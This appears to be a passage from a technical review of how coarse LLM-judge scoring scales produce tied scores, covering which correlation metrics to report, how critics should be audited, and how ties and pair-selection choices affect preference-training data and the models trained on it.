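tau-b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)),

where n₀ is the number of pairs, n₁ the number the judge ties and n₂ the number the reference ties.

Gondara and colleagues give an example with three answers that the reference ranks a, b, c from best to worst. A binary judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It puts two pairs in the right order and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b divides by √(2 × 3), or 2.45, instead of 3, which gives 0.82. Because a and b are tied, a system that uses this judge picks the best answer only half the time.

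Tau-b gives a higher value because each tie makes its divisor smaller. It can therefore favour a scale that often produces ties, as it did with DeepSeek's scores in Gondara and colleagues' experiment.

| DeepSeek's scale | Prompts with a tied top score | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top answer matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 78% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 51% |
| 1–5 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58% |
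| 0–100 | 45% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 61% |

Accept-or-reject ranks first by tau-b but last by both tau-a and agreement with GPT-4's top answer. It also ranks first by tau-b for Nemotron and second for Qwen.

Gondara and colleagues recommend tau-a or Somers' D. Somers' D leaves out pairs tied in the reference but keeps pairs that only the judge ties, and it equals twice the half-credit accuracy minus one. Landesberg's main judge had an average tau-b of 0.26, but its half-credit accuracy of 55.2% corresponds to a Somers' D of only about 0.10.

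Tau-a isn't a perfect guide to selection either. Suppose another judge ranks the three answers a, c, b. It always picks a, the best answer, but its tau-a is only 0.33, half that of the accept-or-reject judge, because it puts b and c in the wrong order. Recovery and the share of prompts with the right pick measure selection directly.

### Which tied prompts need a better judge

If a stronger judge is too expensive to use on every prompt, a developer might call it only when the top two scores are close. This did not work in Landesberg's tests. Nearly every prompt had a tie for the top score, so the gap couldn't show where the stronger judge was most needed.

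Among prompts with a tied top score in the main data, replacing the judge's pick with the best answer would have added about 12 points out of 100 when the average score was below 70, but only 5 when it was above 90. A low average score is therefore a better reason to use a stronger judge than a tie alone.

Asking the judge for a 95% confidence range around each score also helped. Landesberg sent the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges to a perfect selector, which improved quality by 1.2% over sending a random quarter. The best possible selection of prompts would have improved it by 4.7%. The ranges were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still useful for choosing which prompts to send.

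### What an audit of a critic should report

An audit should use candidates similar to those the critic will have to choose between, from the same models and in the same numbers. Any deliberately bad answers belong in a separate test. The audit should then report:

1. The judge's exact version, prompt and scale, how it produces its final score, and the share of replies that contain a valid score.
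2. Who or what produced the reference labels, whether that source is related to the judge, and how often the labels tie.
3. The pair tie rate and the share of prompts with a tied top score.
4. Accuracy on the pairs with different scores, alongside half-credit accuracy on all pairs.
5. Recovery and the share of prompts where the critic picks the best answer, with random tie-breaking.

If the critic compares answers side by side, auditors also need to report how they balanced the order of the answers and how much the critic still favored an answer because of its position. Gondara and colleagues recommend reporting the tie probability, or the number of effective levels, alongside any count of distinct scores.

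Margins of error should come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg does, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. In the main benchmark, the margin on recovery was 4 points either way with about 1,300 labelled prompts and about 2 points with all 5,000. A few hundred prompts can therefore be enough to show that a critic barely beats random choice, but choosing between two similar critics may take thousands.

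## What tied scores do to preference data

When scores tie, a best-of-n system still has to return an answer, but a developer building preference data has more options, such as dropping the pair or guessing which answer is better. The choice affects what a model trained on the data learns.

### Ten thousand pairs

Suppose a developer uses Llama 70B to label 10,000 pairs similar to those in the Tülu audit, scoring responses on the 1–5 scale. At the audit's rates, and if GPT-4's preferences are correct, Llama would order 5,010 pairs correctly and 740 wrongly, and tie the other 4,250.

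| How the developer handles ties | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 5,750 | 5,010 | 740 | 87% |
| Tosses a coin | 10,000 | 7,135 | 2,865 | 71% |
| Uses weighted scores | 10,000 | about 7,430 | about 2,570 | 74% |

The last row uses the earlier rough estimate that probability-weighted scores are right on 57% of the larger open judges' Tülu ties.

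The coin tosses add 2,125 correct labels and 2,125 wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 4,270 with or without the coin tosses, so on average the extra labels carry no information about which answers people prefer.

Dropping tied pairs gives cleaner labels but removes 43% of the data. The loss isn't random, because a judge is more likely to give the same score to answers of similar quality. The two answers about the Moon would be dropped, for example. The remaining pairs are more often easy to tell apart, such as a correct answer and an incorrect one, so a model trained on them gets many examples of how to avoid a bad answer but fewer of how to improve a decent one.

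Software can also break ties in unintended ways. *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) labels the first answer the winner if its score is strictly higher and the second answer the winner otherwise, so every tie goes to the second answer. This does little harm in that study, because both answers are independent samples from the same model and most of the data is labelled with reward models, which rarely tie. With a 1–5 critic, the order could matter a great deal. If the better answer always came first, all 4,250 of Llama's ties would be mislabelled, and only 50% of the 10,000 labels would be correct.

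### Dropping doubtful pairs or guessing

Yin and Shi ran an experiment that comes close to comparing dropping tied pairs with labeling them by coin toss. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts, and two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each chose the better answer. The reward models agreed on about 6,300 pairs and disagreed on the rest. Yin and Shi then used SimPO, a method similar to DPO, to train Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on different versions of the labels.

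The table shows the average score on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Labels used in training | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 42.6 |
| Random labels on every pair | 10,000 | 46.4 |
| Skywork-Reward's labels | 10,000 | 56.4 |
| ArmoRM's labels | 10,000 | 54.7 |
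| Agreed labels, disputed pairs dropped | 6,000 | 55.9 |
| Agreed labels, random labels on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 54.6 |
| Agreed labels reversed | 6,000 | 36.6 |

Random labels on the disputed pairs lowered the score by only 1.2 points compared with dropping them. Using a reward model's labels on those pairs also made little difference. The score was 0.5 points higher with Skywork's labels and 1.2 points lower with ArmoRM's. Most of the improvement came from the agreed labels, and reversing them left the model worse than before training.

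Training with random labels on every pair still improved the model by almost 4 points. Training it to imitate randomly chosen answers from the same data gave almost the same score (46.5), so the improvement probably came from exposure to GPT-4o's writing. A developer therefore can't conclude that preference labels were informative just because the model improved after training on them.

Disputed pairs differ somewhat from tied ones because the two reward models ranked the answers in opposite orders, whereas a coarse critic may give both answers the same score even when one is clearly better. The results also come mainly from one small model, and differences of about a point could be noise. Still, they suggest that a few thousand randomly labeled pairs are wasteful but not disastrous when most of the other labels are good.

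Dropping too many pairs can also hurt performance. When Yin and Shi required three judges to agree, 4,000 pairs remained and the AlpacaEval score fell from 52.2 to 50.8. When they required four, 3,000 pairs remained and the score fell to 46.7. The stricter filters should have made the labels more reliable, but apparently not by enough to make up for the lost data.

### Checking pairs that already have labels

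The same critic does more damage as a filter if ties count as failures. Suppose all 10,000 pairs are correctly labeled, and the developer keeps a pair only if Llama scores the chosen answer higher. The filter discards 4,990 correctly labeled pairs, about half the dataset. It would discard only 740 if it removed just the pairs where Llama scores the rejected answer higher.

Real datasets contain some wrong labels, which makes the choice less obvious. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and Llama's rates are the same for these pairs. When Llama orders the answers in one of these pairs correctly, it contradicts the label.

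| Filter | Sound pairs kept | Wrong labels kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Removes contradicted labels | 8,334 | 499 | 94% |
| Removes contradicted labels and ties | 4,509 | 74 | 98% |

Dropping the pairs whose labels the critic contradicts removes half the errors and 7% of the sound pairs. Dropping the ties as well catches most of the remaining errors, but discards nine sound pairs for every error it catches. This might be worthwhile for a small test set that has to be accurate. For training data, the developer could send the ties to a stronger judge or have the critic compare the answers side by side.

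A critic with finer scores will contradict more labels, because it picks a winner in many pairs that a coarse critic would tie. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a reward model to score the answers in five public preference datasets. In four of them, including the Tülu mixture and UltraFeedback, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Llama 70B contradicted 7.4% of the Tülu labels, but would have contradicted about 29% if it had broken its ties at random. A low rate of contradiction from a coarse critic is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

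The reward model's disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't prove that those labels are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or involved nearly identical answers. The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the five. Their first version kept only pairs in which the reward model agreed with the label, the prompt was well written and the chosen answer had a fairly high reward. It had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than the Tülu mixture. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher when trained on this version than on the Tülu mixture (54.2 against 54.0, averaged over 14 benchmarks), but was slightly worse at following instructions.

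Adding back 17,000 math and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs with less well-written prompts raised the average to 56.0 and more than reversed the loss in instruction following. The strict filter had evidently removed useful pairs. But the study can't isolate the effect of checking the labels, because the recipe also selected for topic and prompt quality.

### Pairing the best answer with the worst

A developer can avoid many ties by generating several answers to each prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Yuan and colleagues did this with four answers per prompt and dropped pairs with equal scores, so they lost a prompt only if all four answers tied.

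Because the scores varied between runs, they averaged three for each answer, which makes exact ties rarer still. But the differences may be random.

Suppose all four answers are equally good, and the judge gives each one a 4 three-quarters of the time and a 5 otherwise. With one score per answer, all four tie 32% of the time. With the average of three scores, they tie only 6% of the time. The pipeline would then produce a chosen and a rejected answer for 94% of such prompts, although there is no difference for a model to learn. Dropping exact ties removes few of these false preferences when the scores are noisy averages. Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores would be safer, and a developer could set that gap by scoring the same answers again and measuring how much the averages change.

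The method still improved the model in 2024, so enough of the labels must have been right to outweigh the wrong ones. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after a first round of training on 3,964 new pairs, and to 20.4% after a second round on 6,942.

### When the answers grow alike

Repeating this process also makes the chosen and rejected answers harder to tell apart, because both come from a model that keeps improving. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score both answers with the additive rubric. Over those rounds, the gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the answers became more similar in the model's internal representations.

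Wang and colleagues argue that this weakens training, based on how DPO updates a model. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the update is proportional to

(1 − σ(r̂)) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)).

The first factor is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right preference. The second is the difference between the change that would make the chosen answer more likely and the change that would make the rejected one more likely. If the answers are nearly the same, the two changes nearly cancel. The paper's theorem limits the size of this difference to at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations.

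This explains how learning could slow down, but in the same experiment the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose in every round, from 11.0% after the first to 19.7% after the fourth. The ninefold figure may also exaggerate the convergence because the rubric stops at 5. As the responses improve, more of the preferred and rejected ones can reach that score even if the preferred ones are still better. The cap can't explain why the representations also grew more similar, because they don't depend on the rubric.

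The proposed remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one, and the pair counts only if the chosen score is higher.
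3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and its best one replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher.
5. DPO on the updated pairs turns the current model into the next one.

Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. They brought Llama 3.1 8B to a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary method. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, at 33.7% against 32.9%.

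Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers. With these alone, the 8B model reached 29.1% after four rounds, almost as much as with the full method. The future model helped more once AlpacaEval adjusted for answer length (27.9% with it, 25.7% without). The coarse scale may be one reason the future model added little. Its answer has to score higher than the current best answer, which is impossible if the current model has already given one of its own answers a 5.

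Both the ordinary method and the new one also improved considerably when Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with AutoJ-13B, an external judge. Wider gaps make labels easier to get right, but they don't make up for a weak judge.

### A pool of very unequal models

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss institutions, shows how far a developer can widen the gap. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed preference dataset for which 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered each prompt. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, and the final score was the average of the four scores.

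Pairing the best answer with the worst produced 245,898 pairs, with scores crowded at both ends of the scale. The chosen answer scored at least 4.9 in 86.5% of pairs, and the rejected answer scored below 2 in 96.7%. The average gap was 3.77 points out of a possible 4.

Saturation at both ends of the scale does not affect which response these labels mark as preferred. A judge that gives every good answer a 5 and every bad one a 1 still separates the two. In 97.9% of the pairs, the scores were at least two points apart, so they would still differ if Xu and colleagues had rounded them to whole numbers.

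Saturation can still affect which good answer is chosen. Half of the chosen answers scored 4.998 or more, so on many prompts several strong models probably came very close to the top score and tiny differences decided the winner. The judge's own model supplied 21.6% of the chosen answers, while another Qwen model supplied only 16.2% despite a higher average score (4.69 against 4.65). The judge may have slightly favoured its own answers in close contests, or its model may have produced more excellent answers along with more weak ones. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference.

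The dataset lacks pairs of two good answers. Twenty-four answers form 276 pairs, and the method keeps only the most extreme. Three small models supplied 73% of the rejected answers. The dataset can teach a model to write like a strong model rather than a weak one, but it contains almost no examples like the two answers about the Moon.

A later stage of training partly fills this gap. The model being trained writes eight or twelve answers to each prompt, depending on its size, and a judge picks the best and worst. Because these answers come from one model, they should be much closer in quality, so the precision of the judge's scores matters more. Xu and colleagues used a newer 27-billion-parameter judge for this stage and scored only helpfulness, because the four qualities were strongly correlated.

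### What close contrasts are worth

Xu and colleagues justify the wide gaps with the Delta Learning Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns from the difference between two answers, however good or bad both are. Yin and Shi take nearly the opposite view, that the quality of both answers matters more than the gap. They tested this by changing which models wrote the answers to their prompts. They had another model rate the quality gap from 0 to 10, and used MATH-500 to measure whether the trained model could still solve math problems.

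| Answers in each pair | Rated gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 37.7 | 19.6 |
| Both from GPT-4o | 1.20 | 52.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 1B | 5.48 | 52.4 | 16.8 |
| Both from Llama 3.2 1B | 4.80 | 43.3 | 16.6 |

When GPT-4o wrote the better answers, close pairs improved chat performance as much as wide ones did. Wide pairs helped much less when the 1B model wrote both answers, so the size of the gap can't be the only factor. Mathematics scores fell by about 3 points in both runs with rejected answers from the 1B model and rose slightly with the close pairs.

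The close pairs may also have had cleaner labels, since their results match those of the run in which both reward models agreed on every label. This could explain part of the difference.

The Apertus experiments show a similar trade-off on a larger model. Training the 70B model on the fixed dataset raised its average chat score from 19.5 to 39.5, but lowered mathematics from 35.7 to 34.2 and instruction following from 88.5 to 84.1. The overall average still rose by 2.1 points, so Xu and colleagues had good reason to use pairs with wide gaps. Training on the model's own answers kept the mathematics and instruction-following scores level but raised chat only to 24.2. The two methods also differ in ways other than gap size, and the final recipe uses one after the other.

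Close pairs are therefore valuable if their labels are informative, but they are also the pairs a coarse critic is most likely to tie. Yin and Shi could use them because their reward models output decimal scores, but the labels depended heavily on the judge. Gemma 3 4B's labels matched Skywork's on only about 53% of the pairs, yet training on Gemma's labels gave the highest AlpacaEval score of the four judges tested (54.8). Judges may disagree on such close pairs because they reward different qualities, and a model can learn from either set of labels.

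### Human ratings lose preferences too

Data from human judges can also lose close preferences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), people rated two answers on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. They had to choose one unless both answers were too bad to compare. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three preferences that were closest to each other.

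The two answers had the same helpfulness rating in about 27% of pairs. In 45.5% of these ties, the people still consistently preferred one answer, so labels derived from the ratings would have missed a real preference in about 12% of all pairs. Another 7.4% of pairs had different ratings but no overall preference, so the labels would have indicated a preference where there was none.

The human raters saw both answers when they rated them, unlike a critic that scores one answer at a time. Some of the ties therefore came from the five-point scale itself, not from the lack of a second answer for comparison.

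In early experiments, preferences derived from the ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training reward models, so Wang and colleagues collected preferences directly. The original ratings were still useful: a reward model trained to predict the helpfulness rating reached 93.0% on RewardBench, while the best one trained only on the direct preferences reached 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then the preferences gave 93.7%. The problem seems to be turning ratings into winners and losers, which discards how high the two scores were and gives no label to a tie. A developer who already has separate scores could train a reward model to predict them before discarding the ties.

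The strength of a preference helped as well. An ordinary reward model trained on the preferences alone got 91.5%. The version that reached 92.7% multiplied each pair's training loss by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Here r is the reward the model gives an answer and m is the strength of the preference. Weighting pairs by m keeps the close pairs in the data but gives them less influence. Wang and colleagues found that this made little difference to DPO, with the model scoring 52.9 on Arena-Hard with the weights and 52.8 without them.

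Djuhera and colleagues audited a version of the HelpSteer data with preferences based on average ratings. The reward gaps between its chosen and rejected answers clustered around zero, and training on it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the Tülu mixture. The small gaps may not be the reason, though, because HelpSteer is also much smaller and 35% of its prompts were of average quality or worse.

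### Does the scale change the trained model?

Gondara and colleagues tested how the scoring format affects trained models, although they trained on single answers instead of pairs. DeepSeek scored the UltraFeedback answers in each of the five formats. For each format, the researchers kept the top-scoring answer to every prompt, breaking ties at random, and then selected the highest-scoring 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the selected answers. They trained 66 models in total, with three runs for each setting, including comparison runs on random answers, the longest answers and the full collection.

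Four judges compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the best available UltraFeedback answer. The table shows the gain in win rate over training on random answers when half of the prompts were kept. Each range covers the four judges.

| Format used to select the answers | Gain over random answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.6–8.6 |
| 1–5 | 5.4–11.0 |
| 0–100 | 3.8–9.1 |

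Selection produced statistically reliable gains under all four judges with the 1–5 and 0–100 scales, and under three judges with accept-or-reject. But no format reliably beat another under more than one judge, even though accept-or-reject left the top score tied in 78% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the formats are equally good. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons (four judges, each with three amounts of data), and worse than those trained on 0–100 selections in 11 of 12. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

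The formats also selected very different data. When Gondara and colleagues kept 10% of the prompts, the selections from any two formats overlapped by only 2% on average (the answers in both divided by the answers in either). Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections were good enough to beat random data.

Ties should do less harm in this kind of training than in preference training. If two good answers tie for the top score, the model can learn from either, so choosing at random does little harm. In a preference pair, one of the two must be labelled as rejected, and a wrong guess trains the model to make the better answer less likely. The similar results across formats therefore don't show that a coarse scale is safe for labelling pairs.
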